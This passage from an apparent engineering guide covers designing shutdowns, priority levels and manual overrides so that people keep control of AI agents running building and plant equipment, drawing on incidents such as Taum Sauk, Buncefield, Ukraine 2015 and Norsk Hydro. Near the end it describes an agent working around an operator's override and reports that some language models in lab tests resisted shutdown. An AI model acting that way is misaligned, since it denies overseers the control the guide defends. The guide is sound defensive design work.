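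A separate switch near the top of the tank should then have closed the pipeline valves, but it did nothing. At 5:37 petrol began to spill from the roof vents, and a cloud of vapour spread until it was about 360 metres across. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01, which also started a water pump. A spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for five days.

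The switch had a lever for testing it, and a padlock was supposed to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The manufacturer never explained this to the contractor who installed the switch. The contractor's staff, who seem to have thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in, or fall into, a position where the switch could not respond to rising petrol, so testing the backup could disable it.

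IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, adds that the depot had run tanks for months without working backup switches, and that it fitted the new type of switch without assessing the change. Maintenance tests indicated that the switch worked, but operating staff said it didn't. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, the courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

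A second switch of the same type would not have helped much, because the same contractor would probably have left off its padlock too. This is another shared failure that the simple voting arithmetic leaves out. A better switch would stop the flow whenever its lever was out of position. Forgetting the padlock would then have interrupted a delivery, and someone would have had to find out why.

### Building a shutdown the agent cannot change

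The agent may read the protection system's signals so that it can act to avoid a trip when one is near. It must not be able to write to any part of the system, including the trip level, the delay, the voting logic and the alarm settings, since changing any of these can disable the shutdown as completely as turning it off. The surest way to prevent this is to have no connection that can carry a command to the protection system. A password is weaker, because an agent with access to work orders and emails may find it there.

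An independent protection system also needs its own sensor, simple logic and way of stopping the process, such as a relay that cuts the pump's power. At Taum Sauk, the protection system had separate sensors but shared a computer with the control system. Hendron and colleagues found that a programming error in September 2005 had disabled the backup shutdown for one of the two pumps. This made no difference on the day of the failure, because that pump had already stopped. Neither AmerenUE's staff nor an agent could have introduced that error if the probes had cut the power through a relay.

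The trip level should come from the harm, working backwards:

trip level = lowest harmful level − rise during the delay and shutdown − measurement error − allowance for waves

The people who set the probes at Taum Sauk seem to have started from the desired operating level rather than the lowest harmful level, which was 1597.0 feet, the low point of the wall. RIZZO points to a simpler rule that would have been good enough. The original design called for two feet of clear wall above the water, so the probes should have hung about two feet below the top of the wall, with no survey needed.

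That margin had already shrunk by accident. The old level scale was attached to the wall and had sunk with it by about a foot, so when staff read 1596 feet, the water was at 1595. The new instruments measured true heights, but staff kept the target at 1596, so the reservoir's normal level rose by a foot. Replacing a sensor can change the actual limit even when the number on the screen stays the same, so engineers need to recheck the whole calculation after every replacement.

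An alarm should sound before the protection system trips and shuts down the equipment. At Taum Sauk, only the upper probe could raise the alarm, and the shutdown also required that probe. If the lower probe had stayed at its original height and could raise an alarm by itself, operators would have had some warning before the pumps stopped. The agent's permitted range should end well below both the alarm and shutdown levels. A protection system is for rare emergencies, and if an agent triggers it every week, people will be tempted to add delays and raise probes, as they did at Taum Sauk after a single unexplained trip in 2004. After a trip, the agent should lose control of the equipment until a person has found the cause.

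Someone other than the person who runs the process should approve changes to the protection system. The plant superintendent at Taum Sauk was responsible for both output and dam safety, and RIZZO recommended considering whether to split the two roles. The same conflict arises when a company judges an agent by the energy it saves and asks the team responsible for those savings to set the agent's limits.

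### Letting a model propose and a program check

Fixed limits judge each command by itself. Some research groups have tried a stricter arrangement, in which a language model can only propose commands and a separate program tests each proposal before the equipment receives it. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, designed one for chemical plants that have developed a fault. It works like this:

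1. Monitoring software, which is not a language model, detects the fault and names it.
2. The model receives a description of the plant and the fault, and proposes a set of commands or new setpoints.
3. A simulator calculates what the plant would do.
4. A fixed program checks the result against the interlocks and safe limits.
5. If the proposal fails, the model gets the reason and tries again.
6. If the tries or the time run out, a fallback takes over.

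The researchers tested the scheme on two simulated plants, with ten runs for each fault. One plant mixed liquids from several tanks, and the other was a heated reactor that needed constant cooling. These are the numbers of successful runs for two small OpenAI models:

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: failed pump, clogging or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mixing: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
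| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reactor: fouled cooling surface | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The two models succeeded in 28 and 23 of 30 reactor runs. For the mixing plant, Vyas and colleagues report 60 and 51 successes in 60 runs per model, although the five faults account for only 50 of those runs. The other ten probably had no fault. In the runs with faults, the weaker model succeeded in 41 of 50.

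A failed run on the reactor did not mean an accident, since failures include cases where the checker rejected every proposal and the fallback kept the plant running, as designed. The weaker model never left out a device it needed to switch on, but with the weakened pump, 71 of its 184 activations were of devices that should have stayed off. A simple list of the devices permitted for each plan would have blocked these before the simulator had to run, and the researchers suggest something similar.

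Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so newer ones would probably do better. Even the perfect score on the mixing plant is limited evidence, since 50 runs without an error are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The reactor runs averaged about 50 seconds each, which is too slow for equipment that can do harm within a minute or two.

The checker is a bigger concern than the model. It can only simulate faults that someone has already described, and the test plants were simulations, so the results don't show what happens when the simulator doesn't match real equipment. Even an accurate simulator can start from a false reading. At Taum Sauk, a perfect simulator that started from the false reading of 1593.7 feet would have approved several more minutes of pumping. The shutdown with its own sensor is therefore still necessary, however good the checker is.

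An earlier experiment from the same group used real equipment, though only two small laboratory heaters with a fan cooling one of them. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to hold the average temperature steady. The model's average error was about 1.0 degree, compared with 0.8 for a conventional controller. Each decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73 seconds. The temperatures kept changing during that time, so the model's corrections were often out of date. In a simulation of the same heaters, a decision took about 12 seconds.

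According to the paper, a fallback or a human operator takes over when the model runs out of tries. In the heater experiment, however, the system applied the best proposal it had, even if none had passed the check. That does little harm with a heater limited to 0.3 watts, but on larger equipment it would let an agent's rejected command take effect once its tries ran out. A buyer should ask the vendor what the equipment does after the last rejected proposal, and ask for a demonstration.

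The same experiments show why the model should not do the checking. When one model predicted how a heater would warm over 30 seconds, its final temperature was 3.3 degrees too high because it used rough arithmetic for the heat flow. An ordinary program can do that calculation correctly in a fraction of a second.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to check a language model's proposed commands. The first applies fixed rules to check, for example, that a named valve exists and that the plant can move from its present state to the next. This takes almost no time, so the model can have many tries, but it would accept a temperature that the cooling system can't reach. The second uses a simulator, which catches that error but takes longer and so allows fewer tries. Plants that change both their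 operating mode and their setpoints need the two checks in sequence. The tutorial also lists cases where a language model is unsuitable, including faults that existing rules already cover and processes that need a response within milliseconds.

### Safety decisions and the cost of tight limits

Nine government agencies, including CISA and ASD's ACSC, write in joint guidance that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and that a model can make up plausible but false information. They also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

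The guidance doesn't draw an exact line between safety decisions and other decisions. A practical rule for an agent that controls equipment is to let it choose among safe commands but not decide what counts as safe. For example, an agent controlling a pool's chlorine could choose a level between 1 and 3 mg per litre, but it couldn't decide that 4 is acceptable today because the pool is busy, or that a safety shutdown was a false alarm and the dosing pump can restart.

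The objection is that such limits may forfeit much of the benefit of using an agent. Vendors want agents to handle unusual conditions, but a limit based on past operation will stop an agent in those conditions. In the simulated reactor, for example, opening the cooling valve further no longer helped once the cooling surface became fouled, and the successful remedy was to reduce the flow of raw material. Restricting that flow to its usual range would have blocked the remedy. The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues notes more generally that conventional methods have no ready response to a fault that nobody anticipated.

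Trips can also damage equipment, so the engineer at Taum Sauk who wanted fewer of them had a valid reason. The backup probes there triggered a rapid shutdown, which put heavy stress on the pipes and tunnel, and RIZZO notes that repeated trips could significantly shorten the life of the equipment.

The benefit of running equipment closer to its limit is often small and can be calculated. At Taum Sauk, each pump could move up to 3,000 cubic feet of water a second. At that rate, the 15 minutes needed to raise the full reservoir by a foot would add 2.7 million cubic feet, or about 1.4% of its capacity. Keeping the water two feet lower would therefore have reduced AmerenUE's stored water by about 3%, which nobody seems to have weighed against the loss of the dam.

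The objection is stronger against limits that engineers have set by habit than against limits that come from a physical danger, so the two kinds need different treatment. The usual range of a flow or a temperature is a reasonable place to start, and people can widen it as evidence builds up. The controller should log every command it blocks so that an engineer can review the list each month. If most of the blocked commands would have been safe and useful, the range is too narrow. Until people widen the range, the agent can ask a person to approve a command outside it.

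The height of a wall and the dose that burns skin don't change as people gain experience with the agent. A year without a trip doesn't justify raising the trip level, because the agent may have stayed well below it all year, or the probes may not be working.

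## Building manual controls that work without the agent

An operator at a distant control centre stopped the last pump at Taum Sauk with a command that needed a working network and control system. People also need ways to control equipment when either has failed, or when an agent keeps sending its own commands. The five common kinds of manual override differ in how much of the system they bypass.

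### Five ways to take over

| Override | What it bypasses | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off-auto switch | Agent, network, BMS and usually the local controller | Power, a working motor starter, someone at the panel |
| Emergency stop | All normal control | Someone within reach, and a machine that is safe to stop |
| Mechanical release or crank | All electronics and the power supply | Access, strength, time and an intact linkage |
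| Breaker | All control of the equipment on its circuit | A safe failure state for everything on that circuit |
| Software override | The agent's command | Network, local controller, often a server, a login and a high enough priority |

A hand-off-auto switch sits on or near a motor's starter. In "auto" the controller decides whether the motor runs, in "off" the motor stays still, and in "hand" it runs regardless of the controller's command. A caretaker can use the switch without understanding the software. But if the installer wired a freezestat only into the "auto" side, turning the switch to "hand" bypasses the freezestat as well as the agent. Safety devices belong on the part of the circuit that both positions share. The switch also needs a spare contact that reports its position to the BMS, or the agent will detect only that the fan isn't responding. Many variable-speed drives have just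 a "hand" key on their keypad, which works without the BMS but still depends on the drive's software.

An emergency stop is a red button that cuts power to moving parts and stays in until someone twists or pulls it out. International machine-safety standards require that releasing the button must not restart the machine, because someone may still be inside it. Restarting takes a separate, deliberate command. An agent makes this rule easier to break because its "on" command may stay in the controller, unlike a person's single press of a start button. If the emergency stop only interrupts that command, the machine restarts when someone releases the button. A relay should therefore keep the machine off until someone presses a start button beside it, and the controller should delete the old command.

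Cranks and handwheels work without any power, but they are slow. On some valve actuators the motor also re-engages as soon as the technician lets go, and drives the valve back to where the agent wanted it, so the technician has to disconnect the actuator first. This is a rough way to plan staffing:

people needed = number of devices × minutes for each ÷ minutes available

Suppose a building has 40 valves, each takes six minutes to crank by hand, including the walk, and frost damage would begin in two hours. To finish in half that time, the building needs 40 × 6 ÷ 60 = 4 people. A school with one caretaker can't rely on cranks for that many valves.

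Opening a breaker cuts power to every device on the circuit at once, and each goes into its failure state. At Minnechaug, that would have shut down other essential systems along with the lights. An electrician can avoid this by putting the equipment that the agent controls on separate circuits from the alarms and fallback controllers. Someone also has to check which equipment will start when the power returns.

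People use software overrides most because they can apply them from a desk, but these overrides also share the most parts with the agent. They are useless when operators lose access to their own devices, as happened at an office building in Germany. Even when everything works, the controller needs a rule for choosing between the operator's command and the agent's.

### Sixteen levels of priority

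BACnet, the most common standard for communication between building controllers, has a rule for resolving conflicting commands. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* describes a typical conflict, in which a schedule, the facility manager and a service technician may all send commands to the same equipment. BACnet gives each output 16 slots, numbered by priority. A command puts a value into one slot, and the equipment follows the value in the filled slot with the lowest number.

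Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, a controller maker's manual, describes 16 priority slots for commands. A sender empties a slot by writing a special value called NULL to it. If all 16 slots are empty, the equipment takes a preset default. A command that arrives without a priority goes into slot 16, which has the lowest priority.

Most buildings need only a few of the priority levels. Beckhoff's *Priority controller* uses five: 1 for emergency shutdown, 5 for critical functions such as frost protection, 7 for a person at the control cabinet, 8 for an operator at a screen and 15 for the control program. An agent fits at level 14, where its commands override the control program's but not a person's, and the control program serves as the fallback.

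Here is how that would work for the fan that supplies air to a school hall. A dash means an empty slot.

| Time | What happens | Level 5: frost protection | Level 8: operator | Level 14: agent | Level 15: control program | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent sets 40% | – | – | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 10:00 | An operator finds the hall stuffy and sets 80% | – | 80% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
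| 11:00 | The hall empties and the agent sets 20% | – | 80% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 12:00 | The operator clears the override | – | – | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 13:00 | The agent fails and its entry expires | – | – | – | 60% | 60% |
| 14:00 | Frost protection stops the fan | 0% | – | – | 60% | 0% |

At 11:00 the controller accepts the agent's command and reports success, but the fan doesn't change speed. The agent therefore needs to read back both the actual value and the level in force.

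At noon the fan drops to 20%, not the 40% it was running at before the operator's override, because the agent changed its entry in the meantime. The operator's screen should therefore show what will happen before anyone clears an override. Typing 40% at level 8 would create a new override at 40% instead of handing control back.

If the operator forgets to clear the entry, the fan stays at 80% through the night and the following weeks, whatever the agent sends. The 16 slots have no timer, so an entry stays until something clears it. A failed agent's last command would also stay in slot 14, so the local controller has to clear it when it expires.

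The agent can also write at the wrong priority level. If its software leaves out the priority, its commands go to slot 16 and never take effect, because the control program always fills slot 15. If the agent writes at level 8, it shares a slot with the operator, so the later command replaces the earlier one, and the agent could clear a person's override by writing NULL. Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* states that users can command or release any level their privileges allow. The agent's account should allow only level 14. A BACnet controller may accept commands from any device on the network, so a gateway between the agent and the controllers should enforce the same limit.

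Manufacturers use some priority levels differently. Beckhoff uses level 7 for commands from a person at the cabinet, Siemens lists it as "available", and Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) reserves it for delaying the start of heavy equipment. A building with controllers from several manufacturers needs one written list of what each level is for, and all the controllers should follow it.

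Some values have no slots. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains that physical outputs always have them, but manufacturers decide whether stored values, which often include setpoints, have them. Without slots, each command replaces the one before. An operator could set a classroom to 22 °C and lose the change five minutes later when the agent sends its next setpoint. Agents mostly write setpoints, so a buyer should check whether each setpoint the agent can reach has slots. If one doesn't, the local controller needs a separate "operator in charge" setting that blocks the agent's commands.

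### Changing over without a jolt

A fan can drop from 80% to 20% without harm, but a sudden change in a large pump or steam valve can damage pipes or trip a protection system. A conventional controller can cause such a change because it adds up errors over time.

The two-term radiator controller from the earlier example is still set to 25% per degree of error. A technician holds the valve at 60% by hand while a delivery keeps the outside door open. The room stays cold all morning, and the second term grows to its limit of 100%. Once the door is closed and the room is only 0.4 degrees too cold, the technician switches back to automatic. The controller adds 10% for the present error to the 100% it has stored, opens the valve fully and overheats the room.

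To prevent this, the controller keeps recalculating the second term while a person is in charge:

second term = actual valve opening − Kp × e

Here that gives 60 − 25 × 0.4 = 50%. When the technician switches back to automatic control, the controller calculates 10% + 50% = 60%, the valve's current position, and adjusts the valve gradually from there. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. When the technician switches to manual, control should also start from the valve's current position. Raise and lower buttons do this automatically, but a knob moves the valve to whatever position the knob was last set to.

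When an operator's override ends, the agent may be working from a plan that is hours out of date. The local controller can copy the equipment's actual value into the agent's slot before clearing the operator's slot. The hall fan would then have stayed at 80% at noon until the agent read current conditions and sent a new command, subject to the usual limit on how fast the speed may change. This smoothing should not apply to an emergency stop.

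### Ukraine, December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, attackers began opening circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. About 225,000 customers lost power. Operators watched cursors move across their screens. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the attackers had changed the passwords so that staff could not log back in.

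The attackers also tried to prevent remote recovery by wiping computers and corrupting the devices that passed commands from the control rooms to the substations. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) points out that the control rooms could not have closed the breakers even with working computers. Idaho National Laboratory counts at least 57 substations where breakers opened, and at least 16 that lost their connection to the control rooms because of the corrupted devices.

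The breakers could still be operated on site. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers. One company, Kyivoblenergo, had lost 30 substations and restored power to all 80,000 affected customers by 6:56 p.m., less than three and a half hours after the attack began. All three companies restored power within three to six hours.

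SANS doesn't give the number of crews. If each substation took 45 minutes including the drive, one crew could have handled four in the time Kyivoblenergo needed, so 30 substations would have required about eight crews. Idaho National Laboratory found that the companies were still operating breakers by hand more than two months after power was restored.

Crews also needed to know which areas had lost power, but thousands of automated calls blocked Kyivoblenergo's call centre for three hours, so customers could not report outages. Building operators face the same problem on a smaller scale if their floor plans, valve lists and staff phone numbers are on the server that has failed.

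CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) relies on interviews with staff at six organisations, and its investigators could not independently examine the technical evidence. But the accounts agree on how power was restored. The case is strong evidence that local controls work when the equipment has them and trained people can reach it, but weaker evidence about grids with fewer field staff. SANS warned that companies more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large areas this way. Sobczak and Behr report that temperatures were unusually mild that day, which also helped.

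### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, discovered ransomware on its network early on 19 March 2019. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* reports that the attack disabled 500 servers and 2,700 PCs, and that staff took the whole network offline to stop the ransomware from spreading.

Four of Hydro's five business areas kept producing at close to normal levels by using what the company calls "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures". The fifth, which presses aluminium into shapes such as window frames, was at about half capacity two days after the attack, according to Argus' *Hydro extruding still hobbled by cyber attacks* (2019). Hydro reported that by 26 March three of the area's four units had reached 70–80%, while the fourth was almost at a standstill.

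Much of Hydro's manual work after the ransomware attack was paperwork. Hydro's security chief, Torstein Gimnes Are, explains in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons* that production was not directly connected to the office network, so most factories could keep running. But they had lost their customer lists and order books. At the plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, which normally employs 1,180 people, salespeople put on safety gear and carried printed orders to the machines. A Belgian plant was barely affected because its sales manager distrusted computers and printed all the orders every Monday.

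Some machines had to be run by hand, and Hydro spokesman Halvor Molland told the regulator that nobody in the workforce had experience of doing this. Retired workers came back to help, but their exact role is uncertain, because BloombergQuint describes pensioners at one Norwegian plant printing and sorting orders. Molland did not accept headlines saying that they had saved the company, but he thought Hydro had automated too far in places and removed "a few too many buttons."

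Most of Norsk Hydro worked without its normal computers for six to eight weeks. The company put the total cost of the ransomware attack at about 800 million kroner, roughly $90 million at the time. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (BloombergQuint and Briggs, 2019) gives lower figures of $60 million to $71 million. These figures all cover the whole attack, so they don't show the cost of manual operation alone.

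For a building with an agent, the equivalent of the Belgian ring binder is a printed sheet beside each panel that lists the normal settings, the safe range and the order in which to start things. Staff also need to practice running the plant room by hand for an hour every few months. Otherwise, they may find out in January that the only person who knew how has retired.

### When an override does harm

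People can override automation when it is right, as the operators did at Three Mile Island. A manual override should therefore replace the agent's command but leave the interlocks and protection system in force. Before a person overrides a command, the screen can show the measurement behind it. For example, an operator who is about to turn off a noisy fan should see that the carbon dioxide in the hall is at 1,400 parts per million. For the few overrides that could injure someone, such as restarting a burner after a trip, the controller can require a second person to confirm.

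A much more common problem is that someone overrides a setting for a good reason and then forgets it. A fan's power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so a fan that draws 10 kilowatts at full speed needs about 5.1 at 80% and 0.6 at 40%. If the agent would have averaged 40%, leaving the hall fan at 80% for six months would waste nearly 20,000 kilowatt-hours. Forgotten overrides also make the agent look worse than it is, because it seems to be running equipment it can't control.

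The usual remedy is an expiry time. An override of the hall fan could last four hours, with a warning half an hour before it ends and a button to extend it. But an expiry must never start a machine that someone has switched off, because that person may be working on it. An "off" override should produce reminders until a person clears it, and anyone working on the machine should also padlock its power switch in the off position.

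A hand-off-auto switch's setting can't expire, so it has to be visible. The BMS can list every override and every switch that is not in "auto", oldest first, and a named person can review the list each week. The BACnet standard (ASHRAE, 2020) describes a property that records when the last command arrived. ASHRAE's *IC 135-2020-32* (2024) shows that a related property can identify the source as a device or a network address. Neither property records a person's name or reason, so the operator's screen should prompt for both.

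Stopping equipment can also be dangerous. PropertyCasualty360's *Norsk Hydro ransomware attack is severe but all too common* (2019) reports that Hydro's potlines, which process molten aluminium, have to run 24 hours a day. The company switched them to manual control. Molland told Briggs that an uncontrolled loss of power to heavy machinery could cause severe accidents, and that a sudden stop could also release pollution.

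Such equipment needs a staged stop. The elements of an electric duct heater, for example, stay hot after the power goes off and can overheat the duct if the air stops moving. The stop button should cut the heater immediately, keep the fan running for about three minutes and then stop the fan. A timer relay in the panel can do this without the agent or the BMS. The fan also needs its own emergency stop beside it, because someone caught in it can't wait three minutes, and the heater needs a temperature cut-out in case the airflow ends too soon. For equipment that can never stop safely, the override has to switch to manual operation, with enough trained people on every shift to run it.

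### The test for an agent

Each override has to work if the agent is wrong, absent or uncooperative:

- A wrong agent keeps sending bad commands every few seconds. The override must hold against all of them, which a setpoint without priority slots will not do.
- An absent agent can't receive a request. Typing "stop heating the hall" into a chat window fails this test, and so does a stop button on a web page that runs on the agent's own server.
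- An uncooperative agent works around the override. If an operator closes the radiator valve in an overheated classroom, an agent aiming for 21 °C everywhere may see the room cool down and raise the boiler temperature to compensate.

The agent in the last example can work against the operator just by pursuing a goal that the operator's action interferes with. In laboratory tests, some language models have also acted to prevent their own shutdown. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised companies to write contingency plans that assume the control system is actively working against safe operation, and this advice suits both cases.

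An override on a single valve can't meet that standard if the agent still controls everything around it. The building also needs one switch that disconnects the agent completely. E-ISAC and SANS similarly recommend that power companies be able to cut off whole sections of the network and allow only manual operation. In a building, this can be a key switch that breaks the agent's only connection to the gateway. The local controllers then empty every slot the agent has filled, return any other settings it has changed to stored values, and run the fallback program. The agent must have no other route to the equipment and no way to close the switch again.

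## Deciding who can override whom and who holds the credentials

A manual override can work and still be useless to the person who needs it, because someone else's command has priority or someone else has the password. In many buildings nobody has chosen the order of priority, so it depends on what the installer and suppliers happened to set up, and people discover it when they try to take over.

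### Ranking the parties for each actuator

Six parties may have a claim to command the same equipment:

| Party | What it knows best | Usual means of control |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant | How the room feels, and who in it is ill | Wall thermostat, phone app |
| Site operator | The condition of the plant | BMS login, keys to the panels |
| Owner | Legal duties and budgets | Contracts, sometimes a master password |
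| Vendor | The software | Remote login, updates |
| Utility | The load on the grid | Signals to thermostats, often through the vendor |
| AI agent | Readings from many systems at once | An account on the BMS |

No single order suits a whole building. For each actuator, whoever sets up the agent can ask who would suffer from a wrong command, who would notice it first and who could respond within the time to harm. Starting and stopping may also need different orders. This is a plausible ranking for a block of rented flats:

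| Action | Who decides, highest first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Heating a flat | Occupant, site operator, agent | The occupant feels the cold first |
| Cooling a flat | Occupant, utility, agent | Heat can make the occupant ill |
| Restarting the shared boiler after a fault | Site operator only | Someone has to look at the burner first |
| Starting the garage exhaust fan | Anyone, including the agent | Extra ventilation rarely hurts anyone |
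| Stopping the garage exhaust fan | Site operator only | Exhaust fumes can build up |

Interlocks and protection systems apply to all six parties, and no party gets a command that can stop people from leaving through an exit door.

A BACnet priority list can enforce this order between competing commands, but it can't control who can change the equipment's software or change who has access to it. A party with either power can undo the whole ranking, so the list for each actuator should also name who holds these powers.

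### The thermostats that Xcel locked

Xcel Energy, a US utility, pays customers in Colorado to let it adjust their thermostats on the hottest days. Customers can normally cancel an adjustment, but Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reported that 22,000 of them lost control of their thermostats for hours on 30 August 2022. One of them, Tony Talarico, found his thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C) while it was 90°F (32°C) outside.

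Some customers reported on social media that it was 88°F (31 °C) indoors, and nobody has explained why their homes were so much warmer than Talarico's setting. The 22,000 are the customers whose thermostats were locked, so the number who tried to change the temperature is unknown.

Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, defended the lock. Customers had joined voluntarily, for a $100 credit and $25 a year, and had agreed to give up some control. An unexpected outage in Pueblo had coincided with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning. The lock was the first in the program's six years. According to WPXI, Xcel stated on its website that customers could not override an event in a rare system emergency.

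This is a reasonable defence. If demand exceeds supply, a utility may have to cut off whole districts, which stops air conditioners even in homes that never joined the scheme. A reserve is also less useful to the grid if customers can cancel it at the hottest moment, when most of them will want to.

The objection is that people can't consent to a lock they don't know about. Talarico had not known that a lock was possible and did not think the situation justified one. The sales material does not make the possibility clear. Google's page inviting owners of Nest thermostats to join Xcel's scheme promises that "you will always remain in control". A leaflet from One-Stop Efficiency Shop (2021), which installs thermostats for the business version, says customers can opt out of "voluntary events" without mentioning that some events are mandatory. It adds that Xcel may remove customers who opt out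 too often.

Four months before the lock, Xcel's Colorado subsidiary, Public Service Company of Colorado, had already promised in its *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) to explain enrolment and events better. After the lock, it agreed terms for its 2023 programmes with the regulator's staff, cities and consumer groups. The demand response terms in the resulting *Comprehensive Settlement Agreement* (2022) contain nothing about overrides or medical need. GreaterGrid now promises Xcel customers on an enrolment page that they can "opt out of any event, any time", without mentioning emergencies.

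### What a medical exemption would need

Heat is most dangerous for people who are old, ill or very young, so a utility that can lock thermostats needs an exemption for them. The obvious method is a register where customers declare a medical need when they enrol and confirm it every year. The thermostat itself would store the exemption, so that it still worked if the utility's server failed.

But a register won't include a baby born last week or a visiting grandmother, so the thermostat needs a release button that works immediately, with any questions asked afterward. The utility could stop the yearly payment to people who misuse the button.

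The exemption need not reduce the grid's reserve by much. Suppose each of the 22,000 locked thermostats saves 1 kilowatt, for a total of 22 megawatts. If 5% of households use the exemption, the utility loses 1.1 megawatts. If half use it, the utility loses 11 megawatts, and the scheme is no longer much of a reserve. A utility can estimate the share by offering the exemption during ordinary events and counting how many households use it.

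A temperature limit would protect people who never register or find the button. Thermostats already measure the indoor temperature, so the lock could end automatically at, say, 82°F (28°C), without anyone disclosing an illness. Health advisers should set the limit. Badly insulated homes would drop out of the event first, which would reduce the utility's savings somewhat, but their occupants are also in the most danger.

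The same conditions should apply to any party that may override the normal ranking in an emergency, whether a utility, a landlord or an agent acting for either. The written ranking should state who can declare the emergency, how long it lasts, what limit still applies and how the person affected can opt out.

### Facebook's engineers outside their own network

Xcel deliberately took control away from its customers, but people can also lose control by accident when their means of regaining it depends on the system that has failed. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance at Facebook, a command meant to measure spare network capacity disconnected all the company's data centres. A program that checks such commands should have blocked the command but had a bug.

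Facebook (2021) explains why the repair was slow. The engineers' normal and emergency routes into the network were both down, and many of their diagnostic tools had failed. The company sent people to the data centres, but these are designed to be hard to enter, and the equipment inside is hard to modify even with physical access.

A more colourful version of the story is that the engineers' badges no longer opened the doors. Krebs on Security (2021) passed on a tweet by a New York Times reporter, whose sources at Facebook had trouble entering its buildings, and suggested that this might explain the delay. In NANOG's *Disaster Recovery Process*, a discussion among network engineers, one contributor objected that offices are not data centres and that important sites have guards with keys. Facebook's account supports the claim that security procedures delayed the engineers, but it doesn't mention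 badges, so it isn't evidence that card readers shut them out.

Facebook considers the trade-off worthwhile because strict security helps every day and an outage like this should be rare. That may be right for a data centre, but in a hospital's boiler room, any delay at the door leaves staff less time to prevent harm, so they need a mechanical key that they can reach at night.

The failure of the emergency route is the more useful warning for buildings. A second login is not a backup if it depends on the same network or password server as the first. Facebook had regularly practised losing a data centre or a whole region, but had never practised losing the network that connects them. Building operators can rehearse a network failure on a smaller scale by switching off the building's network for an hour and asking the caretaker to get into the plant room and take control of a fan.

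### An update for the wrong lock

In August 2017 the US company LockState sent some of its door locks a software update meant for a different model. CE Pro's *Failed Firmware Update Takes Down 500 LockState Smart Locks* (2017) reported that more than 500 customers were affected. The locks could no longer connect to the company's servers, so LockState couldn't send them a correction.

Every lock still had a working override, a physical key, according to IBTimes UK's *Airbnb guests locked out as 'fatal' software update cripples hundreds*. But many of the locks were on holiday lets, and Security Sales & Integration's *Smart Locks Lobotomized After Failed Automatic Update* reported that about 200 Airbnb customers were affected. Hosts had bought the locks to give each guest a code instead of a key. Graham Cluley's *Hundreds of ‘smart’ locks bricked by flubbed remote update* adds that those codes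 were stored on LockState's servers. A guest whose code didn't work therefore needed the physical key, which the host kept.

The owners had let the vendor change the software at any time, and that day this permission overrode everything else they had set up. A lock can be designed to refuse an update meant for another model, and to restore its previous software if it can't reconnect within ten minutes. Such a rollback would not have saved the Nest thermostats, because their bug took about two weeks to appear. For slow faults like that, owners need to be able to delay all but urgent security updates until other customers have run them for a month. For a holiday let, a spare key in a box with a mechanical combination would have been a sufficient backup.

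### The office locked with its own security key

Later in 2021, an engineering firm in Germany lost contact with hundreds of light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers in an office building it had equipped. Intruders had entered through an unprotected internet connection, erased the programs on three-quarters of the devices and locked them. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reports that staff had to switch the lights on and off at the circuit breakers and ran the building by hand for several weeks.

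The devices used KNX, a common European standard for building automation. KNX devices have an optional security key, a password that prevents strangers from reprogramming them. According to CISA's *KNX Protocol* (2023), the weakness affects devices with no key set. Whoever sets the key first controls the device, and the rightful owner often has no way to reset it.

The manufacturers could not remove the key. The engineers called in Limes Security, which eventually recovered it from one of the locked devices. The intruders had used the same key on all of them, so the building was working again half an hour after the engineers entered the key. Recovery would have been much harder if each device had had a different key.

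This account comes from the company that solved the problem, and it did not name its client. The devices kept no logs and there was no ransom note, so nobody knows who the intruders were or what they wanted. Limes Security soon heard of similar attacks, including one on a building where the installers had forgotten to remove an internet gateway used during construction. CISA has also received reports of attackers using the weakness.

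The KNX Association did not allow resets, arguing on its support page that if outsiders could reset a forgotten key, the key would protect nothing. That is true of a reset over the network, but not of a button inside a locked cabinet, because anyone who can reach the button can already cut the wires. Eberstaller found in *House of Br1cks* that most comparable devices the investigators had looked at have some kind of factory reset.

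### Controllers that obeyed strangers in Lviv

In January 2024, the heating failed in Sykhiv, a district of about 100,000 people in the Ukrainian city of Lviv. The city's heating company blamed hackers. They could do harm just by sending commands, without locking anyone out of the devices the way the intruders in Germany had.

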